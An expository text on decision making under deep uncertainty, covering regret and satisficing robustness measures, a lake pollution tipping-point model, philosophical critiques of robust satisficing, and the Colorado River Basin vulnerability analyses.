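Regret measures avoid this problem but can make a strategy look safer than it is. When the limit is 30, C has acceptable regret in all six futures, but it scores 0 in one of them, so saying that C "succeeds in every future" would be misleading. Analysts who count futures with small regret should also report the scores. If every strategy on the list fails in some plausible future, they should look for a new one.

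### Near misses and ruin

A count of failures doesn't measure how severe they are. With a minimum score of 50, A and C each fail once in the original table. But C scores 30 when it fails and A scores 0, which might be the difference between a city rationing its water and running out.

A count of the futures in which a strategy has low regret does not measure how badly it fails in the others. Suppose A scores −1,000 in the fifth future instead of 0. Its average falls from 80 to −120, so Laplace's rule now picks C. Its largest regret rises from 50 to 1,050. But A still has regret of at most 10 in four of the five futures, so that count still ranks it first.

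When a choice could end in catastrophe, analysts need another way to account for severity. They can set the threshold at the level of ruin rather than at the ordinary goal. If a score below 20 means ruin, A leads to ruin in one of the original five futures, and B and C in none. This threshold can't separate B from C, so it works best as a screen. Planners first reject strategies that lead to ruin in more futures than the planners will accept, then compare the rest on their ordinary goals.

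They can also report a measure of how bad the failures are, such as the average shortfall. When A misses a target of 50 in the original table, it misses by 50 points, while C misses by 20.

Some measures deliberately omit severe cases. McPhail and colleagues include a version of minimax regret that uses the 90th percentile of regret instead of the maximum. In a study with 1,000 futures, this version excludes the 100 largest regrets. That helps if one strange model run would otherwise determine the ranking, but it would also leave out a disaster that occurs in 50 of the futures.

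None of these measures includes a catastrophe that nobody put in the model. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) extends minimax regret to this case by adding a "residual" state for everything the analysts couldn't describe. The residual state gets a weight, m, for the degree to which it belongs among the possibilities. A safe option then beats a risky one if:

m × largest regret of the risky option in the residual state > weighted largest regret of the safe option in the listed states

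Suppose the safe option's largest regret in the listed states is 30, at full weight, and the risky option could be 200 points worse than the safe one in the residual state. The safe option wins if m is above 0.15. The calculation shows the assumptions behind a precautionary choice, but the planner has to supply both m and the 200-point difference by judgement.

### A lake with an unknown tipping point

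The lake study by Lempert and Collins applied several definitions of robustness to a problem with a severe failure that may be permanent. The pollutant that the town wants to release is phosphorus. Past some concentration, the lake starts to recycle it and turns cloudy. ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), a university course exercise that rebuilds the model, gives the equation with these values:

next year's phosphorus = 0.2 × this year's phosphorus + natural inflow + the town's pollution + 0.25 if the lake is past its tipping point

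The natural inflow averages 0.1 a year. The town gains 1 point of utility for each unit of pollution it releases and loses 10 points for each year that the lake is cloudy. If the town releases 0.4 units a year, one cloudy year cancels 25 years of gains. The town also loses a smaller number of points whenever it has to cut its pollution.

The tipping point determines whether the damage is permanent. If the town completely stops polluting a cloudy lake, phosphorus settles at (0.1 + 0.25) ÷ 0.8, or about 0.44. A lake with a tipping point of 0.6 will therefore recover, but one with a tipping point of 0.3 will stay cloudy.

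The town believes the tipping point lies between 0.3 and 0.9, with a best estimate of about 0.8. It can take measurements, but these become precise only as the lake gets close to the tipping point, when there is little room for error.

Each strategy is a rule with three settings: the initial pollution, the most it can rise in a year, and a safety margin below the estimated tipping point. One of the study's three definitions of robustness accepts slightly less than the best performance in return for less dependence on the town's estimate. It uses a weighted average of regret:

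weighted regret = z × expected regret if the best estimate is right + (1 − z) × expected regret under the worst alternative

Here z is the town's confidence in its estimate. When z is 1, the formula gives the same ranking as expected utility, and when z is 0, only the worst alternative counts. Under another definition, a strategy is robust if its regret is acceptable over a wide range of tipping points. The last definition favours strategies that keep options open.

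Lempert and Collins report that the three definitions of robustness identified similar strategies as the most robust. McPhail and colleagues instead summarise the study as finding that the optimal, precautionary and robust approaches gave similar results, which is a different comparison.

The course exercise reproduces only part of the original study. It compares strategy A, which is optimal if the town fully trusts its estimate, with a much more cautious strategy G.

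| True tipping point | Utility of A | Utility of G | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15.2 | 7.3 | 8.0 for G |
| 0.3 | −310.8 | −17.4 | 293.4 for A |

If these were the only two possibilities, A would have the lower weighted regret only when 293.4 × (1 − z) was less than 8.0 × z. For A to be the better choice on this measure, the town would have to be about 97 per cent confident, or odds of 37 to 1, that the tipping point was 0.9.

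Lempert and Collins treated regret of up to 12 as acceptable. In the exercise's figures, G's regret stays within this limit at every tipping point tested, while A's exceeds it when the tipping point is below 0.6. ENGS 199.20 points out that the limit is arbitrary. With a limit of 5, G would fail at a tipping point of 0.9.

This example also shows why Lempert and Collins preferred robust strategies only when the uncertainty was deep and there were many options. A town that is 99 per cent sure the tipping point is 0.9 should choose A. A town that can choose only A or G must either accept a terrible worst case or give up about half of its possible gains, whereas a strategy in between might avoid most of both losses.

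*Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem* (Singh, Reed and Keller, 2015) later studied a similar lake and found that the strategy with the highest expected utility deteriorated severely under deep uncertainty.

Lempert and Collins also argue that robust approaches capture the spirit of the precautionary principle in a form that people can calculate. The philosopher Jan Sprenger reaches a similar view in *Environmental Risk Analysis* (2012). If precaution means always choosing the act less likely to end in disaster, a tiny increase in risk rules out an act, however large its benefits. Sprenger proposes instead dismissing a hazard only when several models with different structures all show it to be negligible.

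Ranking options by expected utility can go wrong, as it did with the Sumatran rhino. Analysts used experts' probability estimates to rank ways of saving the species, and captive breeding came first. Policy makers adopted it, with disastrous results. The programme was especially vulnerable to accidents in the captive population, so its ranking depended heavily on the estimated probability of such accidents.

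### How often the measures disagree

Researchers have compared measures on realistic plans as well as invented ones. In *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (2015), Herman and colleagues tested two regret measures and two satisficing ones. McPhail and colleagues report that the choice of measure in that study could significantly affect which plan ranked first, although the two regret measures tended to agree.

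In 2016 Giuliani and Castelletti compared the classic rules in a study of Lake Como in Italy. The lake's operators keep the water high to supply farms in summer, but low water gives better protection against floods. According to McPhail and colleagues, Giuliani and Castelletti concluded that planners who use a rule that doesn't match their preferences may underestimate how well the system will perform.

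McPhail and colleagues then used 19 operating policies for Lake Como, tested in 28 climate futures, and 72 water supply plans for Adelaide in Australia, tested in 125. For every pair of plans, they checked whether two measures ranked the plans in the same order. For example, they compared minimax regret with maximax, which uses only a plan's best result, and with "undesirable deviations", which adds up how far the worse half of a plan's results fall below its own median.

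| Measures compared | Adelaide water supply | Como flooding | Como irrigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret and maximax | 92% | 50% | 78% |
| Minimax regret and undesirable deviations | 63% | 97% | 6% |

For flooding on Lake Como, minimax regret and maximax agreed on which policy was more robust in only half of the 171 pairs, about as often as they would by chance. In Adelaide, the two measures gave similar results. On Lake Como, minimax regret and undesirable deviations almost always agreed about flooding, but for irrigation they ranked the same policies in nearly opposite orders. So a planner can't assume that two measures will agree just because they agreed in another study, or even on another goal in the same study.

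The undesirable deviations measure rates how steady a plan's performance is, regardless of how good it is. A plan that scored 10 in every future would have no deviations, so it would rank above C in the earlier example, which scores at least 30 everywhere. When one plan consistently outperforms another, the rules defined at the start never rank it lower, though they may tie the two. Measures of steadiness can rank it lower, contrary to McPhail and colleagues' suggestion that the two plans will keep their order under any measure.

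Combining steadiness with average performance doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Eker and Kwakkel (2017), in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, used the largest regret alongside this ratio:

(average score + 1) ÷ (standard deviation of the scores + 1)

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores vary. In the five-future example, A gets 2.0, C gets 3.7 and B gets 51. The plan that always scores 10 gets 11, well ahead of A and C. *How robust is a robust policy?*, which compares five measures on European energy policy, recommends looking at the average and the spread separately, so people can see how much performance they would give up for steadiness.

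Measures based on regret are more alike, but they can still lead to different choices. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), the climate policies with the smallest maximum regret and the smallest average regret were similar until 2050. After that, they differed in when the world starts removing more carbon dioxide than it emits. *Low-regret Strategies for Energy Systems Planning in a Highly Uncertain Future* (2025) compares ways of using biomass across 1,000 futures. Turning it into hydrogen had the second-lowest maximum regret but did much worse on average regret.

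Averages can also favour a strategy that relies on a single estimate. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) tests rules for replacing bus engines when the buses' future mileage is uncertain. The rule that treated the estimated probabilities as correct ranked first on average performance over all the possibilities but second on minimax regret.

### Matching the measure to the decision

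McPhail and colleagues advise planners to start from their type of goal. A city must have enough water to meet demand, so it makes sense to count the futures in which it does. The US Bureau of Reclamation similarly used fixed performance limits for the Colorado River. If the city also worries about paying for reservoirs it turns out not to need, regret in cost is a better measure because it shows how much the city overspent. An agency with a fixed budget for restoring a stream may want the greatest ecological benefit, so it can compare scores directly. The worse the consequences of failure, the more weight planners should give to extreme futures.

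Many decisions involve more than one of these concerns, so analysts should calculate several measures. If one strategy ranks first on all of them, there is no need to agree on a single measure. If the rankings differ, the analysts can look for the futures that cause the difference. In the five-future example, A beats both alternatives in every future except the fifth, so the planners should discuss how bad that future would be and whether they could improve A's performance in it.

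ENGS 199.20 notes that analysts and decision makers often revise thresholds after seeing the results. This can be reasonable, since people may not know what they would accept until they see what is possible. But it also lets someone adjust the threshold until a favoured plan ranks first, so analysts should record their original thresholds and report the rankings under those too.

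## Whether robust satisficing is a sound rule

RDM's developers advise planners facing deep uncertainty to prefer a strategy that is good enough over a wide range of futures to one that is best in a single expected future. This rule is known as robust satisficing. The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad found its appeal easy to explain but saw two gaps in the argument for it. The rule may depend on a hidden probability judgement, and its supporters had not explained why planners should look for a strategy that is good enough instead of the best one.

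### The case for robustness

The main alternative is to make a best guess at the probabilities and maximise expected utility. The philosopher John Broome recommends this for climate policy, although he accepts that the evidence doesn't settle the probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad object that a plan that is best under one guess may be disastrous under other probabilities that the evidence also allows.

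The lake example from the previous section illustrates the danger. If the tipping point is either 0.9 or 0.3 and the town is 99 per cent sure that it is 0.9, the expected utility is 11.9 for the bold strategy (A) and 7.1 for the cautious one (G). If the town is only 90 per cent sure, these fall to −17.4 and 4.8. When the evidence can't distinguish between 99 and 90 per cent, it seems reckless to choose the bold strategy just because 99 is the best guess.

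Some decision theorists therefore give the planner a set of probability assignments, one for each view that the evidence allows. Philosophers sometimes picture this set as a committee whose members each have definite probabilities. The planner must still combine their advice. One rule permits any plan that at least one member ranks first, so a single member could authorise the bold strategy. A stricter rule permits only plans that every member ranks first, and there may be none. Other rules compare plans by their lowest expected utility across the members, or by a mixture of the lowest and the highest, much as Wald and Hurwicz did with scores.

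Mogensen and Thorstad object that all these rules give too much weight to one or two members. Here are invented scores for two tax policies under different degrees of market failure.

| Policy | No market failure | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| Y | 81 | 25 | 21 |

If the evidence allows any probabilities for these three conditions, X's expected score can be anywhere from 20 to 80 and Y's anywhere from 21 to 81. A rule that compares only the highest and lowest values picks Y by one point, even though X has the higher expected score whenever the probability of moderate market failure is above about 2 per cent. Under robust satisficing, the planner would count how many of the allowed probability assignments make each policy acceptable, so the less extreme assignments would also affect the choice.

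### Hidden probabilities

Before planners can say that a strategy succeeds in "most" futures, they have to decide how much each future counts. That looks like the kind of probability judgement RDM is meant to avoid.

Mogensen and Thorstad trace the problem back to a 1972 paper by the operations researchers Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta, who studied first decisions that limit what planners can do later. They defined robustness like this:

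robustness of a first decision = acceptable long-run plans it leaves open ÷ all acceptable long-run plans

If a city has eight acceptable plans, buying a site that leaves six of them open has a robustness score of 0.75, and buying one that leaves three open has a score of 0.375. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta noted that their measure is equivalent to Laplace's rule if every acceptable plan scores 1 and every other plan scores 0.

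The same is true of RDM's count of successful futures. In the earlier five-future example, strategy A scored at least 50 in four futures. If we replace each of those four scores with 1 and the other with 0, Laplace's average is 0.8, which is also the share of futures in which A succeeds. Ranking strategies by this count therefore gives the same result as treating the sampled futures as equally likely and caring only about whether a strategy succeeds.

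Weighting futures equally is not neutral, because the result depends on how analysts describe the futures. Suppose a reservoir plan fails if water demand grows by more than 2 per cent a year, and the analysts consider growth of 1 to 4 per cent. If they space their futures evenly by growth rate, the plan fails in two thirds of them. If they instead space the futures evenly by the time demand takes to double, which is roughly 70 years at 1 per cent, 35 at 2 per cent and 17.5 at 4 per cent, the plan fails in only one third.

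Starr's domain criterion, in its original form, has a similar problem. It counts probability assignments instead of futures, and picks the strategy that is best under the largest share of them. In the dinner example, the bistro is the better choice if q, the chance that the guest dislikes seafood, is above 0.3. That is 70 per cent of the possible values of q, so Starr's rule picks the bistro.

Starr openly treated all the assignments as equally likely, which means giving probabilities to probabilities. Savage objected that these second-order probabilities imply an ordinary one. Someone who says they can't give a probability of dislike, but thinks every value of q from 0 to 1 is equally likely, should put that probability at the average, 0.5.

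One possible reply, from Mogensen and Thorstad, is that weights are probabilities only if they apply to rival possibilities, exactly one of which is true, and the committee's members may not be rivals in this sense. The philosopher James Joyce argues that incomplete evidence often calls for an imprecise opinion. The whole committee then represents that opinion, and no single member has the correct probabilities. If 70 of 100 members approve a plan, this describes the range of opinion and doesn't mean there is a 70 per cent chance that they are right.

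The reply doesn't help most RDM studies, because they count futures, and only one future will happen. Mogensen and Thorstad accept that the objection is harder to avoid in those studies. They also point out that RDM's developers often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that one probability distribution in the set is correct and nobody knows which. Even if the weights aren't probabilities, planners still need a reason to give each member of the set equal weight.

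Comparing the robustness of two plans requires weighting the futures only when each plan succeeds in some future where the other fails. If one plan succeeds in every future where the other does, and in some others too, it is at least as robust under any weighting.

This objection also applies less to the conditions found by scenario discovery than to the counts. In the reservoir example, the share of failures depends on how the analysts space the futures, but the limit doesn't, because growth above 2 per cent a year is the same condition as a doubling time below 35 years.

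### Robustness without probabilities

Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010) argue in *What Makes a Good Decision?* that people can compare robustness without probabilities. They rely on info-gap decision theory, another DMDU method, in which the planner starts from a best estimate and asks how wrong that estimate could be before the result becomes unacceptable.

They give the example of a student who wants to study field biology and is choosing between Brown, with three relevant biologists, and Swarthmore, with one. If a biologist leaves Brown, the student can still work with the other two. Brown is therefore more robust to departures, and the student doesn't have to estimate the chance that anyone will leave.

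But suppose Swarthmore's biologist has just turned down several outside offers, while Brown's three are planning to leave together for a new institute. Brown can still withstand more departures, but few students who knew this would go there. The number of departures a college can withstand is a good guide only if departures are about equally likely at both colleges, and deciding whether they are requires a rough judgement of probability.

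Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that, under certain conditions, making a choice more robust also makes a satisfactory outcome more probable. Ben-Haim's lecture notes, *Paradox of Choice* (2018), include a chapter called "Robust-Satisficing is a Proxy for Probability of Survival". Such a proxy is useful when nobody can calculate the probability itself, but people who rely on it need some reason to think those conditions hold.

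Their argument is more convincing when the leading options look about equally good. A student admitted to several excellent colleges can't tell which would be best, because the uncertainty about how well each will suit them is greater than the differences between the colleges. Yet some of the colleges may be much better than others for a student whose interests change. By choosing the most robust one, the student gives up little or no expected quality.

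### Why "good enough"?

Schwartz and colleagues also describe someone who wants $1 million at retirement and asks which investments would provide it under the widest range of conditions. Suppose a cautious fund pays exactly $1 million in 90 of 100 market conditions and $500,000 in the other 10. A second fund pays $3 million in 89 conditions and $500,000 in the other 11. Robust satisficing favours the cautious fund, because money above the target doesn't count.

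Mogensen and Thorstad point out that robustness doesn't require satisficing. Starr's rule is also a robustness rule, but it selects the strategy that is best, rather than good enough, on the most probability assignments. Supporters of robust satisficing therefore need a separate argument for the "good enough" threshold.

Older defences of satisficing don't justify its use in RDM. Herbert Simon, who introduced the term, described a search in which people look at options one at a time and stop at the first that is good enough. This saves effort, but RDM analysts have already scored all the strategies by the time they compare them. The philosopher Michael Slote argued that people may choose less than the best even when the better option requires no extra sacrifice, for instance by accepting a good price for a house when they could easily get more. Applied to plans, this argument might permit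 choosing one that does worse than another in every future. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest avoiding this by treating robust satisficing as a minimum requirement, so that planners can choose among equally robust plans on other grounds.

### The comparison with approval voting

Mogensen and Thorstad defend robust satisficing by treating each probability assignment as a voter. Starr's rule works like plurality voting, in which each voter names one favourite, whereas robust satisficing works like approval voting, in which voters approve every option they find acceptable.

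The table adapts their example, using invented expected scores for three climate policies on 100 probability assignments.

| Number of assignments | Tax alone | Tax and small subsidy | Tax and large subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90 | 60 | 55 |
| 30 | 50 | 85 | 80 |
| 30 | 50 | 80 | 85 |

If the only choices are the tax alone and the tax with a small subsidy, the subsidy policy wins by 60 to 40 under Starr's rule. Adding the large subsidy splits those 60 votes, so the tax alone wins with 40 votes to 30 for each subsidy policy. Under robust satisficing with a threshold of 75, the tax alone gets 40 approvals and each subsidy policy gets 60, and adding the large subsidy doesn't change the other two totals.

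Vote-splitting matters for planning because people can divide a policy into as many versions as they like. Listing flood walls of 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 metres as separate options shouldn't make a relocation programme win.

For the same reason, Mogensen and Thorstad reject RDM's usual practice of defining "good enough" by regret. Suppose a policy is acceptable if its regret is at most 10. At first the totals are the same as before. Then a research programme is added that scores 100 on the assignments in the second row and 20 on all the others. The subsidy policies now have too much regret in the second row, so each falls from 60 approvals to 30. The research programme also gets 30, so the tax wins with 40, although nothing about the tax has changed. With a fixed threshold of 75, the subsidy policies would still have 60.

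Lempert, Popper and Bankes defended regret in their 2003 book on the grounds that decision makers don't want their choice to look foolish afterwards compared with what they could have done. Learning that a score of 100 was possible does give them a reason to be less satisfied with 85, but not a reason to switch to the tax, which scores only 50 on the same assignments.

Mogensen and Thorstad also think regret is the wrong standard for catastrophes, because every policy would have zero regret if runaway warming made the planet uninhabitable no matter what anyone did.

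The voting analogy supports robust satisficing against Starr's rule, but not against every alternative. Mogensen and Thorstad concede that another voting method, with no threshold, might be better still, and consider this the strongest obstacle to their defence. In an example like theirs, the small subsidy beats the tax by 60 to 40 and beats the large subsidy by 70 to 30 in head-to-head votes, so it wins without anyone having to define "acceptable". Under approval voting, the result depends on the threshold. At 75 the two subsidy policies tie, but at 82 the tax wins by 40 to 30, even though 60 of the 100 assignments still favour both subsidy policies over it.

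### Framing the decision

Lempert responds to this kind of criticism by saying that RDM doesn't choose the best strategy. He and his colleagues wrote in 2006 that it reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for decision makers to consider. More recently, Lempert defined RDM by its concepts, processes and tools, without mentioning a decision rule.

Mogensen and Thorstad don't think this settles the question, since Lempert has also called robustness and satisficing "particularly appropriate" criteria under deep uncertainty. They add that any decision aid must assume something about what makes a decision good, or its designers wouldn't know which information to emphasise.

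The answer is more persuasive when people disagree about what the problem is. Lempert and Turner (2020), in *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support*, used the lake model to demonstrate methods for such disputes. Most risk analysis tools suit these disputes poorly because they compare choices within a single framing. A formula for ranking plans wouldn't help the parties much either, because they would disagree about what it should measure.

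Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, regards framing the decision problem as a central contribution of RDM and related methods. Decision theorists usually start with a finished table that has a row for each option, a column for each possible state of the world, and a result in each cell, but in practice somebody has to make that table. Scenario discovery supplies the columns, and the search for repairs and adaptive strategies supplies new rows. Helgeson suggests that the deeper the uncertainty, the more of the difficulty lies in making the table.

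Helgeson's example is a study of Boston's reservoirs by Brown and colleagues, who used a method similar to RDM. They defined success as at least a 95 per cent chance of fully meeting demand in any given year, then calculated which combinations of temperature and rainfall would cause the existing system to fall short. The result is a table with two columns, which Helgeson labels "Too Dry" and "Wet Enough". Climate scientists then have to judge the chances of only two broad conditions, which they can do more credibly than forecast the city's climate in detail. The disadvantage is that "Too Dry" groups futures with 90 per cent reliability together with others at 30 per cent.

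Framing can also favour one strategy. Groves and Lempert compared 24 water strategies for southern California and built their scenarios around the failures of one, the best option under the state's demand projections. In one scenario that strategy built too much supply, and in the other it built too little. Those scenarios show what matters for the chosen strategy, but they may be a poor basis for comparing the other 23. Helgeson suggests that analysts can repeat the exercise around a different strategy so that people see the problem in several ways, though this helps only if analysts do it.

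### A standard or a shortcut

Philosophers distinguish between a criterion of rightness, which specifies what makes a choice right, and a decision procedure, which is a way of making choices. The two can differ. Suppose the right act is always the one with the highest expected utility. Parents who calculated expected utility before comforting a child would probably do worse, even by that standard, than parents who acted out of love.

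Thorstad (2025) argues in *General-Purpose Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* that RDM and similar methods are decision procedures, specifically heuristics (practical shortcuts) for institutions. With these methods, analysts deliberately leave out some information and draw only some of the possible conclusions from the rest. Like other heuristics, the methods guide the search for options and the building of a model as well as the final choice.

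This gives Thorstad an answer to the question of why planners shouldn't just maximise expected utility. Planners can accept expected utility as the criterion of rightness and still use RDM, if it leads to good decisions with reasonable effort. London's planners, for instance, needed flood defences on the Thames that would last until 2100, but climate models couldn't reliably predict local conditions that far ahead. A full probability model for such a problem would be very expensive, and might be less accurate than a simpler method because it would overfit sparse data. In a short summary of the paper, Thorstad adds that institutions need to explain their decisions more than individuals do, and that decisions made with methods like RDM are easy to explain.

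This account also makes the hidden equal weights easier to defend. Thorstad mentions the rule of dividing money equally among the available kinds of investment, which sometimes compares well with professional investors' more complex strategies. Equal weights for futures might be a similarly useful approximation. But RDM's supporters could then no longer say that their rankings avoid probability judgements, and they would need evidence that the approximation works. Mogensen and Thorstad note that the method is too new for anyone to have observed its long-run results.

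### The remaining disagreement

Schwartz and colleagues consider robust satisficing the correct standard when information is missing, and would not accept that it is a shortcut. They argue that no amount of thinking or computing can produce probabilities that the evidence doesn't support, so they would give the same advice to a planner with unlimited time and computing power. Someone who accepts both Thorstad's account and expected utility as the criterion of rightness could tell that planner to calculate expected utilities instead.

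This dispute rests on an older one about whether a rational person should always be able to settle on one set of probabilities. Broome thinks planners should use their best guess, while Joyce thinks the evidence sometimes makes any precise guess a mistake. A planner who agrees with Broome has little reason to rank strategies by counting futures, but can still use scenario discovery to identify which probabilities are worth estimating carefully. One who agrees with Joyce has a reason to look for robust strategies, but still has to decide how to weigh the futures and where to set the threshold.

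## Using vulnerability analysis on the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people in the United States and Mexico, but the rights to its water exceed its flow. The Colorado River Compact of 1922 allots 15 million acre-feet (maf) a year, half to the four Upper Basin states (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and half to the three Lower Basin states (Arizona, California and Nevada). A later treaty allots Mexico another 1.5 maf. An acre-foot is the amount of water that covers one acre to a depth of one foot.

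The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the river's largest dams, estimates the river's natural flow, meaning what it would carry if nobody stored or diverted any water. Its *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) gives an average of 14.6 million acre-feet (maf) a year for 1906 to 2024, but only 12.4 maf for 2000 to 2024. Gardner's *The Colorado River Basin Is Running Out of Water* (2026) lists over-allocation, thinner snowpack and increased evaporation among the reasons the river is shrinking.

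Water from the Upper Basin collects in Lake Powell. Glen Canyon Dam releases it downstream to Lake Mead, which supplies the Lower Basin. Rules adopted in 2007 and expiring in 2026 set how much water to keep in each reservoir and whose deliveries to cut when flows fall. RAND helped analyse the river's vulnerabilities in 2012, and Reclamation used related methods in 2026 to compare possible new rules.

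### The 2012 Basin Study

Reclamation and the seven states spent nearly three years on the Colorado River Basin Study, which was published in December 2012. *Adapting to a Changing Colorado River*, published by RAND the next year, describes how RAND analysts identified vulnerabilities and compared sets of improvements.

The study team took possible streamflows from four sources: the recorded flows of the past century, a much longer reconstruction of ancient flows, a blend of the two, and climate models. They combined these with six projections of demand and two assumptions about how the reservoirs would operate after 2026, producing 23,508 futures running to 2060. The team tested the existing system and four portfolios of improvements across these futures, which fits the U.S. Climate Resilience Toolkit's figure of over 100,000 simulations.

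The Bureau of Reclamation's *Technical Report G* (2012) defines failure separately for each goal. For the Lower Basin, one failure was Lake Mead dropping below 1,000 feet above sea level in any month, which is too low for one of the intakes that supply southern Nevada. For the Upper Basin, it was a "Lee Ferry deficit", in which less than 75 million acre-feet flowed past the Compact's dividing point in ten years. Without new measures, Mead dropped below 1,000 feet in 13 per cent of simulations for 2012 to 2026 and 40 per cent for 2041 to 2060. A Lee Ferry deficit occurred in 2 per cent of simulations for the earlier period and 16 per cent for the later one.

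Scenario discovery gave two conditions for a deficit, an average natural flow below 13.8 million acre-feet a year from 2012 to 2060 and an eight-year drought averaging below 11.2 million acre-feet a year. Together they had a coverage of 85 per cent and a density of 87 per cent, while only 19 per cent of all simulations had a deficit at any time. Both conditions were needed, since dropping the first would have added many simulations in which a severe drought interrupted a wetter half-century, most of which had no deficit. The level of demand and the operating rules made little difference.

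The Lower Basin was vulnerable under milder conditions, when flow averaged below 15 maf a year over the long term and below 13 maf a year during an eight-year drought, and flows that low had already occurred.

The four streamflow sources contained different numbers of sequences, so the team repeated some until each source had 1,244. Giving the sources equal weight is a hidden probability judgement of the kind that Mogensen and Thorstad discuss, and it affected the share of failures. By 2060, climate-model flows led to a deficit in 17 to 25 per cent of simulations, while recorded flows led to hardly any. But when the team weighted the sources differently, the conditions for failure changed only modestly.

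### The options that helped in most futures

People submitted more than 150 ideas for closing the gap between supply and demand. The team grouped some into four portfolios and modelled each as an adaptive strategy. In every simulated year, the model checked the levels of Lakes Powell and Mead and the previous five years of flow. If these fell below set values, it added the next option on the portfolio's list.

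In *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges*, Groves, Fischbach and Bloom (2012) report that urban conservation, agricultural conservation and groundwater desalination were consistently effective. In the main study report, the Bureau of Reclamation notes that all four portfolios included 1 million acre-feet a year each of extra urban and agricultural conservation. Planners could start on these measures without agreeing on how the climate would change. Other options, such as importing water from the Missouri River, were useful mainly in the driest futures.

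After 2026, the portfolios reduced vulnerabilities by half or more in every category except flood control, which became slightly worse because the reservoirs were fuller. The portfolios would cost roughly $2 billion to $5 billion a year by 2060, and perhaps $7 billion under the flows projected from climate models. They helped much less before 2026. Few options could be ready that soon, and the team considered the near-term risks generally low.

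The Bureau of Reclamation described the study as "a call to action" and warned that critical imbalances could begin as early as 2025. It acknowledged that the team left some kinds of proposals out of the modelling, partly because of their legal and regulatory complexity. Apart from a water bank for the Upper Basin, the portfolios mostly added supply or reduced demand. They did not test a new way of dividing shortages among the states.

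### Flows since the study

The next ten years were the driest ten-year period on record at the time. Natural flow averaged 11.8 maf a year from 2012 to 2021. An eight-year stretch within that decade almost certainly averaged less than 13, which meets one of the study's two conditions for trouble at Lake Mead. The other condition concerns the average from 2012 to 2060. To bring that up to 15 maf after such a start, the river would have to average:

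(49 × 15 − 10 × 11.8) ÷ 39 = 15.8 maf a year from 2022 to 2060

That is well above the 14.6 maf the river averaged from 1906 to 2024. The same calculation for the Upper Basin's limit of 13.8 maf gives 14.3 maf, so the river would need to recover almost to its long-term average to stay above that limit too. The estimate for 2017 to 2026 is about 11.5 maf, lower than the previous record low and not far above the 11.2 maf that defined a severe drought for the Upper Basin.

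Evan Bloom, one of the RAND analysts, later examined a "severely declining supply" scenario, with long-term flows of around 12 maf. If planners gave this scenario a probability of about 30 per cent, the options in the study's portfolios would probably not be enough, and the basin would need larger changes such as water markets or new pricing.

### Choosing 400 streamflows

Reclamation returned to these methods when it had to replace the 2007 rules. For such a decision, federal law requires an environmental impact statement that compares the alternatives and their effects. The agency published a draft in January 2026, took public comments until 2 March, and issued the final version in July.

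The final version, the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), explains why the agency stopped relying on probabilities. The agency began investing heavily in better streamflow prediction in 2004, but predictions improved only slightly. According to the document, earlier probabilistic projections also failed to convey the real risks and "contributed to insufficient protection against the ongoing drought".

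For the new analysis, the agency chose 400 streamflow traces, each a possible sequence of flows from 2027 to 2060.

| Source | Traces |
|---|---|
| Flows from 1988 to 2023, in their historical order but with different starting years | 36 |
| Climate models | 64 |
| A continuing decline with larger swings between wet and dry years | 100 |
| Random reorderings of flows from a drought in 1576–1600 | 50 |
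| Older climate models, with wet and dry spells ordered as in ancient records | 150 |

The first 200 traces left gaps in the range of conditions, so the analysts used the Kennard-Stone algorithm to choose the other 200. It repeatedly adds the trace that differs most from those already selected, measured by distance on 13 statistics, such as the average flow in the driest ten years. Unlike Latin hypercube sampling, this method fills gaps using traces that already exist.

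The resulting traces are deliberately severe. In at least half of them, the worst ten-year drought is drier than any between 1906 and 2024. Before choosing the last 150, the analysts also discarded 996 of 5,600 candidates as too wet, because they distrusted the highest flows. They applied no matching filter to very dry traces.

Combining the 400 traces with three starting levels for the reservoirs gave 1,200 futures for the draft. The final version's summary refers to 400.

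### One limit on one statistic

In the draft, robustness is the percentage of futures in which an alternative meets a goal. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), analysts defined each goal by choosing a result to track, a threshold, the preferred side of the threshold, and how often the result must stay on that side. For example, one goal requires Lake Powell to stay above 3,500 feet in 100 per cent of months. That leaves a 10-foot margin above 3,490 feet, below which Glen Canyon Dam can't generate electricity and may not release water reliably.

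Analysts then used PRIM to find the flows that separated success from failure. They tested 15 streamflow statistics, over periods of one to 34 years, but gave PRIM only one at a time, so each box was a single limit. For each statistic, they chose the limit that brought the share of predicted successes that did succeed closest to 90 per cent. They then kept the statistic that best predicted failure on average across the alternatives.

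The 90 per cent target applies only to predicted successes. Suppose a plan succeeds in 420 of 1,200 futures. If the worst drought is milder than the limit in 300 futures, and the plan succeeds in 270 of those, predictions of success are right 90 per cent of the time and meet the target. The other 900 futures contain 150 successes and 750 failures, so predictions of failure are right only 83 per cent of the time.

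Using one statistic makes the result easy to explain, but it can't describe failures that depend on two conditions together. The 2012 study needed two limits, one on the long-term average and one on the drought. The analysts accepted this limitation to keep the results easy to interpret. They had more than 100 robustness and vulnerability analyses to explain in the draft, covering 17 resources, including fish, air quality and electricity.

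The best-known example concerns the Supply Driven alternative, which would set releases from Lake Powell mainly at 65 per cent of the average natural flow over the previous three years. Under this policy, Powell is likely to fall below 3,500 feet if flows average less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year during a ten-year drought. From 2012 to 2021, they averaged 11.8 million. Anyone who thinks a drought that bad will recur in the next few decades therefore has reason to expect this alternative to fail, whatever probabilities they give to climate models.

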